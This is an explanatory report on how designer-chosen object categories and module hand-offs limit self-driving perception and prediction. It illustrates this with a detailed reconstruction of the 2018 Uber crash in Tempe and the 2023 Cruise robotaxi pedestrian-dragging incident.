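# How designer-chosen object categories limit what self-driving systems perceive

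## How a self-driving system turns sensor data into named objects

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving within set conditions. Its cameras, radars and lidars (laser distance sensors) produce raw measurements, which the software in most designs turns into a list of objects before it plans a path. Each object has a position, a speed and a name, such as "car" or "pedestrian". The names come from a class list, or label taxonomy, which is the fixed set of object types that the perception software can assign. Designers draw up the class list in advance and keep it short. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Vehicle Automation Report* records four classes for the test vehicles that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other".

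The system uses an object's name to make assumptions about how it moves, where it is probably heading and what the traffic rules require of a driver near it. If the system's list has no name for an object, or the name leads to false assumptions about it, the vehicle can do the wrong thing even when its sensors detect the object correctly. This was part of what went wrong in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

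### From sensor data to a plan

The predominant architecture for ADS software is still a series of modules that run in sequence, with AI doing more and more of the work inside them, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026). At each hand-off, one module passes its result to the next, typically as a set of boxes around objects or a set of trajectories, as in the pipeline described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Some companies, including Wayve and NVIDIA, instead train one model to go from sensor data straight to a driving path, according to *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025).

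A pedestrian walks along the pavement toward a crosswalk as an automated car approaches. The open-source driving software Autoware is a convenient example of how such a car processes this scene, because its developers publish the inputs and outputs of every module.

In the first step, the detection module receives a point cloud, which is the set of points in space that the lidar has measured, and picks out the points that belong to one object. Some configurations add camera images or radar. The default detector in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* is a neural network that covers a square reaching 76.8 metres from the car in each direction and drops any candidate that scores below 0.35. It passes on each remaining candidate as a box with a position, a size and an orientation.

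Classification gives the box a name, and usually the same network draws the box and names it in one pass. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve names: pedestrian, animal, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck, trailer, hazard, under-drivable, over-drivable and unknown. ROS's *ObjectClassification*, the file that holds this list as code, gives a leaf as an example of something over-drivable and an overpass as an example of something under-drivable. It defines a hazard as "an object that can cause danger to autonomous driving". Each name comes with a probability, so the pedestrian might leave this step as "pedestrian, 0.9".

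Tracking then links the detections from one moment to those of the next, gives the object a lasting identity and works out its velocity. The tracker extrapolates each known object to the present, looks for a new detection close to the extrapolated position, and corrects its estimate with whatever it finds there. At ten updates a second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between updates, so the search area can be small. The class already matters at this step. In Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* the permitted distance and size for a match depend on the label, and pedestrians, bicycles, cars, large vehicles and unknown objects have separate motion models. The pedestrian and bicycle models run side by side so that an object can pass from one to the other. The past positions that accumulate in this way are the object's tracking history. (The order of the modules varies: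 the NTSB's description of Uber's software has tracking ahead of classification.)

The prediction module takes the tracked objects and a map, and produces several possible future paths for each object, with a confidence for each path. An earlier edition of Autoware's *map_based_prediction* lists the label as a required input. If a pedestrian moves toward a crosswalk or stops near one, Autoware adds a path across it. Away from crosswalks, it predicts that a pedestrian will move in a straight line at constant speed, and that a car, bus or truck will follow its lane. Uber's designers added an intermediate step in which the software assigned an object a goal, meaning an assumed destination or movement. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the example of an object labeled "vehicle" in a travel lane. The software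 would generally assign it the goal of moving with the traffic in that lane, then combine that goal with the object's tracking history to generate trajectories.

The perception system sends its results to the planner. In Autoware's *Perception*, the message has fields for an object's identity, the probability that it exists, its class labels, position, velocity, acceleration, predicted paths and shape. The planner uses these and the state of the traffic lights to compute a path and speed for the car, which a control module turns into steering and braking. The planner also uses the class labels to apply traffic rules. For example, in Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk*, the first test at a crossing without lights is whether a pedestrian is anywhere on it.

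Planning also receives a cloud of obstacle points and a grid marking areas the sensors cannot reach, neither of which names any objects. Autoware's developers describe the obstacle points as "more primitive than detected objects". The points are enough to make a car stop for a wardrobe lying in its lane, but if the wardrobe is sliding, they don't indicate where it will be in two seconds. This report distinguishes detecting an object, which means registering that something is there, from representing it, which means storing the facts about it that matter for driving in a form later modules can use.

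Even unclassified data depend on the designers' categories. Autoware's obstacle points are supposed to exclude grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags, so the designers have already judged what a car may ignore. In the default lidar setup, unclassified clusters of points reach the tracker only if they lie on a mapped lane.

### Why designers use a class list

One reason is motion. A pedestrian can step sideways and a car cannot, so a motion model that suits cars rules out movements that people make all the time. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a prediction method for objects of uncertain class. Because of that uncertainty, the method had to use a motion model with no constraints, which allows every possible movement and therefore gives less information about which one will happen.

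Traffic law also gives a reason to distinguish between objects, because drivers have different duties toward them. They must let pedestrians cross at a crossing, for example, but not deer. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) worked out how many categories this requires. They listed every behaviour the German road traffic regulations demand and the objects it concerns, then merged objects that call for identical behaviour. Adding distinctions that matter for the severity and likelihood of a collision brought the total to 49 categories. The longest class list they found in a driving dataset for object detection had 23. The extra categories probably matter in practice, since most confusions between the legal categories would lead directly to a broken rule. However, the researchers derived them from a single country's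 code and did not test them in a vehicle.

Training and testing also depend on a list of classes. People label the examples from which a detector learns, and they need agreed names for the objects. Developers usually measure error class by class. Aurora (2021), which develops self-driving trucks, gives two examples. If nine pedestrians are on the road and the system detects eight, its recall for pedestrians is 8/9, or about 89%. If it reports six parked cars and one is actually a dumpster, its precision for parked cars is 5/6, or about 83%. A type of object missing from the list has no recall figure, so a detector can score very well on every class while its developers have no measure of how well it detects anything else.

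### The "other" class and the operational design domain

Designers know that their lists of object categories are incomplete, and one of their two standard ways of coping is to restrict where the vehicle drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. Uber's ODD in Tempe consisted of premapped urban and rural routes, at no more than 45 miles per hour, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. The software enforced only the map, and the human operator was responsible for keeping to the weather limits. A narrow ODD makes some objects rarer, but Uber's restrictions covered only the road, the weather and the vehicle's own speed, so they could not keep a particular kind of object off the route.

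The second device is an "other" class, a label for detected objects that fit none of the named classes. Its effect depends on how later modules handle it. Uber's software assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated its current location as fixed, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the vehicle's path. Aurora, by contrast, says its software tags leftover measurements as generic objects, tracks those that move, predicts their trajectories without a class, and approaches them cautiously. Aurora's description shows that software need not treat an unclassified object as stationary. But it is a company's account of its own product, supported mainly by a video of a box falling off a pickup truck, so it is better evidence of what the designers intended than of how reliably the design works.

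### What an ontology gap is

*Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from the British motor-industry consortium MISRA, defines an ontology as "a set of concepts and categories in a subject area or domain" with their properties and relations. An ontology gap is a thing, state or relation that matters for safe driving and that the system's categories cannot represent, or can represent only with a false assumption attached. The definition includes states and relations because a list of nouns leaves them out. Mori and colleagues exclude them even from their long hierarchy, giving as examples whether a light is flashing and whether vehicles form a queue.

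Sometimes the category is simply missing: a loose horse trots down a road, and the class list has only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

A category can also be too broad. Suppose "pedestrian" covers both a passer-by and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The label is correct for both, but it leaves out the officer's authority to direct traffic. Distinctions can also be lost after perception. Autoware's perception software distinguishes trucks, trailers and buses, but according to the documentation for one of its learned prediction modules, Autoware merges all three into "large vehicle", although buses, unlike trucks, stop at bus stops.

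A false assumption about a category is harder to spot than a missing category, because the list looks complete. For example, a system might have a class for traffic cones but track every cone as a fixed object, even when the wind rolls one across the lane. Autoware 2.0.0 uses a static tracker for objects labeled "hazard". If an oil drum with that label started to roll, the assumption that it was static would be wrong.

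Finally, information can be lost when one component passes its output to another. In a hypothetical case, the cameras detect a stopped van's hazard lights, but the message to the planner has no field for lights, so the car might wait behind the van as if it were in a queue. A real example is Autoware's tracker, which by default estimates the velocity of unknown objects but does not export the estimate.

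Ivanovic and colleagues studied a more common loss of information. A classifier may give an object a 0.55 probability of being a pedestrian and a 0.45 probability of being a cyclist, but the typical interface passes on only the most likely class, so the prediction system treats "pedestrian" as certain. In a large dataset from Lyft, 2.1% of tracked objects changed their most likely class while under observation. Most of the changes were between "unknown" and a named class, but about 14,500 objects switched from one named class to another. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of these changes, so most were not brief fluctuations.

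Ivanovic and colleagues passed the classifier's full set of probabilities to the prediction model, instead of only the most probable class. This improved predictions where the classifier was uncertain, but it can only help if the probabilities reflect that uncertainty, and those in the Lyft data hardly did. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over the classes, which is zero when one class has all the probability. The average for pedestrians was 0.01 in the Lyft data, against 1.44 in a dataset they collected in Tokyo. On the Lyft data, their method did about as well as passing only the most probable class.

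### Failures that are not ontology gaps

Many perception failures have nothing to do with the choice of categories. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the errors in an object list into three types: a wrong state, such as too low a speed; an error of existence, such as a road user the system fails to detect; and a wrong class, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian. In each of these examples, the list allowed a correct entry, but the software recorded a wrong one or none. Better sensors or more training data might fix such errors. A system can also plan badly when its perception is correct, as when a planner has the right position and path for a cyclist but still passes too close.

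Ontology gaps can be separated from ordinary perception errors by asking what would happen if the software made no mistakes within the names and message fields its designers gave it. If planning would still have lacked something it needed, or received something false, the fault lies in the categories or the hand-offs. Most real cases involve a mixture of faults. In Ivanovic and colleagues' example of switching objects, calling a car a pedestrian is an ordinary misclassification, but the interface makes it worse by removing the classifier's uncertainty. Errors also propagate from detection through tracking into prediction, as Stratil and colleagues point out, so several faults have often contributed by the time a vehicle does something dangerous.

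### Where the evidence comes from

Crash investigations provide the most detailed evidence. The NTSB can reconstruct what label an object had at a given tenth of a second, which no outsider could learn otherwise. But there are few such investigations, and because they start from crashes, they miss gaps in the categories that have not yet caused one. The data on the Tempe crash also came from Uber, and the NTSB's findings on probable cause do not assign fault or liability. Recall filings, the reports in which a manufacturer describes a safety defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cover more companies and more recent software, but they are short and the manufacturer chooses the words. A filing can establish that a vehicle mishandled a type of situation without establishing whether the categories were the cause.

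Documentation for public datasets lists exactly which objects researchers can train and test on, though a company's private class list may be longer. Researchers can put an unlisted object in front of a detector hundreds of times and count the failures, but they usually test research models instead of the software in commercial fleets. Through formal analysis of the specification, an engineer can show, before any vehicle moves, that a message format has no place for a fact the planner needs. This analysis cannot reveal a kind of object that nobody thought to write down. Only data from vehicles on the road can reveal such objects or provide an estimate of how often unlisted objects turn up, and a fleet's logs are easiest to search by the names its software already assigns.

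## The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, walked east across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue in Tempe, pushing a bicycle at her left side. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. Software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the company's self-driving division, was driving the car, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

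The road was dry and the street lamps were on. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) to the north. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to use it, but a decorative brick feature on the same median looked like a footpath.

The last six seconds are unusually well documented because ATG gave its logs to the NTSB and played back the sensor data for investigators. They found that the car's recorded speed and movement matched data from Volvo's own modules, but they had no second source for checking the labels and predicted paths.

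### What the software recorded

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The table below follows the log in the NTSB's final report, and each entry applies until the next. The distances are calculated from the recorded speeds and agree to within about 3 metres with the two the NTSB gives, which are 350 feet (107 metres) at 5.6 seconds and 243 feet (74 metres) at 3.9 seconds.

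| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance left (m) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 110 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | 102 | other (lidar, as in all later rows) | static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | 82 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 76 | vehicle | along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | 74 to 52 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between static and the left through lane |
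| 2.6 | 44.6 | 50 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | 48 | bicycle | along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 4 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The radar detected Herzberg first, when she was about 3 metres from the median curb, where the road widens for two left-turn lanes. It estimated her speed, but the software labeled her a vehicle and predicted no path. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown type and could not determine her velocity. A second later it relabeled her a vehicle, and once that label had lasted 0.3 seconds, it predicted that she would travel up the left through lane, next to the car's own. The label then switched back and forth several times before it settled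 on "bicycle".

None of these forecasts put her in front of the car, so the software did not brake for her. The car slowed slightly, but only because the software had planned a right turn at the next intersection.

At 1.5 seconds Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. Her label had gone back to "other", so the software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, because her label was "bicycle" again and her predicted path lay in the car's lane. The software then registered an emergency for the first time. It had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it never labeled her a pedestrian.

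### How changing labels produced a wrong forecast

ATG's software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and tracking history. According to the NTSB's Vehicle Automation Report, both depended on the label the software gave the object.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software kept detecting it but stopped using its tracking history. The software then predicted the object's path using only the object's goal, as if the object had just appeared.

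For a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane, the goal was to move with the traffic in that lane. This is usually right, but not for a bicycle that somebody is riding or pushing across the road.

The software assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" because, the NTSB explains, it could not infer the likely direction of an object it had not identified. Although the direction was unknown, the software treated the object as stationary.

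Pedestrians had an explicit goal only in the vicinity of a crosswalk.

Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right, but these rules gave the software no way to forecast that. It predicted that she would stay still when it labeled her "other", and that she would turn and travel up the road when it labeled her a vehicle or a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her past positions, which would have contradicted both forecasts. Peter Ladkin, a system safety researcher, commented on press accounts of the investigation shortly before the final report came out. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), he pointed out that software that restarts an object's trajectory at each new label cannot apply a rule that the object is on a collision course, whatever it is.

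The NTSB's road measurements allow a rough estimate of how much the tracking history could have helped. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she was about 6 metres from it and had just entered the left through lane, so she was walking at about 1.7 metres per second. That lane is 4.1 metres wide, so at the same pace she would have reached the car's lane about 2.4 seconds later, 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the log first shows her partly in the car's path. A forecast that extended her past movement in a straight line, without any object label, would therefore have been about right while the car was still some 74 metres away.

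The loss of tracking history is probably not the whole explanation. In the log, Herzberg's label stayed "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. She walked about 1.7 metres sideways in that second, and the software was again combining her tracking history with her goal, but it still predicted that she would travel up the left lane. The assumption that bicycles follow their lane seems to have outweighed the evidence of her movement, although the NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on numerous factors that its table leaves out.

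Pedestrians often cross away from crosswalks. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the final report that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, away from crosswalks. ATG knew about the hazard. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorized pedestrian dummies, some of which jaywalked. Operators also told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving.

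Some software still handles such crossings badly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) includes a test in which a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, crosses where there is no crosswalk. Autoware.Universe, an edition of the open-source software described earlier, collided in 78 of 99 runs, including 21 of the 27 that the testers rated low-risk. It braked late and too softly. Late braking can have many causes, so the result does not establish that Autoware's categories caused the collisions.

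### Whether the software could label a jaywalker as a pedestrian

Many accounts of the crash make the stronger claim that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One is IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (November 2019). *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a similar statement, that the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker".

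The claim comes from the NTSB itself. Both of its reports state that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. But this conflicts with the rules the same reports describe. According to the Vehicle Automation Report, pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, but the software could still predict their path from their observed velocities if it continually detected them as pedestrians. That rule would have had no purpose if the software could not label people as pedestrians away from a crosswalk. In the analysis chapter of its final report, the NTSB writes that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking.

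The better reading is that the system had a label for pedestrians but lacked a goal for this one. It could have predicted a path across the road for someone it consistently labeled a pedestrian, but not for someone whose label kept changing to vehicle.

Neither report explains why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. The bicycle may have contributed, since a person pushing one has an unusual outline and the software had no label for the combination. The correct choice from its list would have been "pedestrian", although *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) describes the classifier as failing to consistently categorise the object as a pedestrian with a bicycle.

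### How late the car could still have stopped

ATG limited the software's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², or 0.71 g. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³, so the software needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking.

For a car travelling at speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, maximum jerk *j* and build-up time *t* = *a*/*j*, the stopping distance is

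*d* = *vt* − *jt*³/6 + (*v* − *jt*²/2)² / 2*a*.

The first two terms give the distance the car covers while the braking builds up, and the last gives the distance it covers at full braking. The formula leaves out the time the software takes to compute and the brakes take to respond, so a real car would need more distance.

When the label first became "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second) and was about 50 metres from the point of impact. It would have needed about 42 metres to stop, covering 25.6 metres while slowing to 15.0 metres per second and another 16.2 metres at full braking. At 1.5 seconds, when Herzberg first appeared partly in its path, the car had about 28 metres left and needed about 41.

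To stop within ATG's limits, the car had to start braking no later than about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point, the label was steady and the software was predicting that a bicycle would move up the next lane.

After that, braking within the software's limits would have helped little. If the car had started braking 1.5 seconds before the crash, it would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph, roughly a tenth of a second later than it did. If it had started at 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 35 mph.

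The car could brake much harder than this. Tempe police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At its speed 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop if the brakes had reached full force instantly, and it had about 22 metres left. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to reach full force, the car would have hit her at about 11 mph. These idealised figures suggest that when the software detected the emergency, hard braking could still have removed most of the car's speed.

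### The second without braking

The software began what ATG called action suppression. Whenever avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk, the software held back its planned braking for one second. During that second, the software would verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator would take control. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

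If the situation was still hazardous after the one-second delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car about 4 metres from Herzberg. The software sounded the alert and planned a slowdown, but the data do not show whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

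ATG told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a nonexistent hazard and the car might brake or swerve violently. Ladkin considered this a genuine technical concern, since a car that brakes hard where a human driver would not is likely to cause rear-end collisions. False alarms are a problem for any system that brakes for objects it cannot identify.

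The NTSB accepted that pausing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a developmental system. It objected to combining the pause with the decision not to brake just to make a crash less severe, which left the operator as the only protection in the most dangerous situations. Misclassification was one of the errors ATG had in mind, because it expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software had only misclassified an object. Unreliable labels therefore helped to justify a delay in braking, which made an undetected forecasting error more dangerous.

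The XC90 also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, bicyclists and large animals. ATG switched them off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo's and ATG's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands from two systems. Ladkin was sympathetic to this choice too, because engineers who run two safety systems at once have to analyse every way the two systems might interact.

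The evidence on what Volvo's system might have done comes from Volvo's own simulation and a track test. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, with emergency braking beginning 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and it rated the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of its approach. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, provided some independent support by driving a standard XC90 toward a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

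### Earlier incidents in the fleet

ATG's records list 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which its software was driving. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times by sideswiping it. In two more, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary test car. The test car hit something in the remaining two. In one of these, the operator had steered away from an oncoming vehicle and into a parked car.

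In the other, the test car struck a bent bicycle-lane bollard that was leaning into the car's lane. The NTSB does not report how the software labeled the bollard or whether it detected it at all, so the incident cannot count as evidence of an ontology gap. It does look like the kind of case that a class list handles badly, because a familiar piece of street furniture was in a position the designers might not have expected.

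ATG would not have foreseen Herzberg's case from these records, as none of the earlier crashes involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. The fleet had travelled the same route about 50,000 times. A fault in the forecasting rules could persist through all that driving because it would cause a death only if someone crossed in front of the car, the system kept changing its label for that person, and the operator did not intervene.

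### What ATG changed, and its re-simulation

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. When ATG resumed in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, it had changed most of the rules that contributed to the crash:

- The software kept an object's previous locations when its label changed, and used them together with the new label to predict a path.
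- Crossing the road away from a crosswalk became a possible goal for a pedestrian.
- ATG removed action suppression, and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. If maximum deceleration stayed at 7 m/s², this would have cut the stopping distance at 44.6 mph from about 42 metres to about 32.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed active while ATG's software was driving, after ATG had moved its own radars to a different frequency.

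ATG then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. ATG reported that the new version labeled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. The car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. ATG ran the simulation itself, on the case its engineers had most reason to fix. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which of them made the difference. In particular, it does not test the new rule on tracking history, because the simulated software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and so did not have to handle a changing label. Feeding the old sequence of labels into the new prediction module would have been a harder test.

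ATG told the NTSB that it had seen no increase in unnecessary hard braking since it removed action suppression. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, a much easier setting than a 45 mph road at night.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

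The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The 4 seconds are counted from first detection, when the car was still leaving a curve and most drivers would not have been looking toward the turn lanes. The 2 seconds are counted from the start of the straight section. In a re-enactment, a police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away, but that officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. Visual Expert, a human factors website that agrees with most of the NTSB's analysis, argues that some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision. Two seconds leaves little margin, so the NTSB's "likely" seems fair.

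The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving. Until the autumn of 2017, ATG had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then switched to one operator per car, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, even though checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

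The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that ATG had a technical system-safety team but no standalone operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The final report lists inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists as contributing causes Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which it links to methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

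ATG later began setting up a safety management system, a formal company-wide process for identifying and controlling risks, but in May 2019 its head of operational safety expected the full rollout to take four or five years. According to Ryan et al., prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* states that criminal liability fell on the operator.

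The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require companies that test on public roads to submit safety self-assessment reports, and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and ATG to finish its safety management system. None of the recommendations deals with object categories or path prediction.

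### How much the categories explain

Herzberg's case began with an ordinary perception error, not a gap in the software's categories, which included the right label for her. If the software had applied that label consistently, it could have predicted her path from her velocity, without needing to assign her the goal of jaywalking.

The rules attached to the other labels, by contrast, would have caused trouble even if the classifier had made no mistakes. If someone had ridden a bicycle straight across Mill Avenue at the same spot, and the software had labeled them correctly from the start, it would still have assigned them the default goal of following the lane. It would have correctly labeled a deer walking into the road "other", but would have treated it as stationary until it stood in front of the car. Both are ontology gaps in which a category exists but carries a false assumption. Because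 the software misclassified Herzberg, it applied rules to her that were already wrong for anything crossing the road.

A longer class list would therefore have been an unreliable remedy. A new class for people pushing bicycles would have helped only if the classifier had applied it consistently, which it had not done with "pedestrian". Keeping the tracking history, and letting it override the goal, could have worked with any of the labels that Herzberg received. When she stepped into the left through lane, the car was 74 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop. The main weakness was therefore in the hand-off from classification to prediction, where a change of label erased the software's measurements of her movement. An engineer could have found this weakness on paper by making a table that combined each label with each kind of movement. Ladkin similarly argues that a decent hazard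 identification process would have flagged both the object categories and the lost trajectories.

The categories explain only part of the crash. An attentive operator, a second person in the car, Volvo's emergency braking, or software that braked as hard as the road allowed once it registered the danger could have prevented it or made it less severe. *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2021) analyses the public reports on the crash and sorts the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The forecasting rules belong mainly to the technological domain. Giving each cause a percentage would not make sense, because removing any one of several could have changed the outcome.

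Only one of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. In it, the NTSB criticises ATG for not managing the risk of a limitation the company should have anticipated. That emphasis makes sense for a vehicle still in development, which needs other protections because its makers expect it to fail. It would be less adequate for a car with nobody behind the wheel to correct a wrong forecast.

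## Other crash investigations: a lost pedestrian, a crossing truck and stationary obstacles

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in a Nissan had hit the woman first and thrown her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi struck her, stopped with her underneath, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

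Most of what outsiders know about the software's part in the crash comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis with long passages removed, including most of the description of the perception software. Exponent worked from Cruise's data and could not guarantee that the data were complete. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the published parts with a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct into a single timeline. He advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

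### How the software lost the pedestrian

The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her. Koopman estimated the speeds in the first two rows from a graph.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
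| −2.0 | The software begins to lose track of her | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph | 0 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Before the Nissan hit her, the software had tracked the woman for 35 seconds and correctly labeled her as a pedestrian. The self-driving car sped up while she crossed in front of it because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. But the law also allows "any other action" that protects the pedestrian, so it is arguable whether the car broke it.

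The software was also predicting paths for the woman and the Nissan, and about 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, those paths were consistent with a collision between the two. But the software checked each path only against the robotaxi's own plan, and Exponent found that it did not consider whether the Nissan might hit her. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software had no way to represent such a collision or to predict where the woman would go afterwards. It had labelled both the woman and the Nissan correctly, so a longer class list would have made no difference.

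She spent about 1.7 seconds on the Nissan's hood and roof. Within a second of the first impact, the software was labeling and tracking her only intermittently, and it last labeled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her.

### Braking for space with no name

The software could brake without the label. It detected an unknown object that it could not track accurately and "occupied space" in front of the car, and it braked and steered right in response to the occupied space. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, because Cruise's designers had programmed the software to treat an unidentified obstacle as a possible person. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software treated an unidentified object as stationary. Occupancy prediction extends the detection of occupied space to the whole scene by estimating which parts of the car's surroundings are filled.

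In San Francisco, the rule took effect too late to help much. The robotaxi slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit the pedestrian, losing about 5% of its kinetic energy, and braked hard only after the impact.

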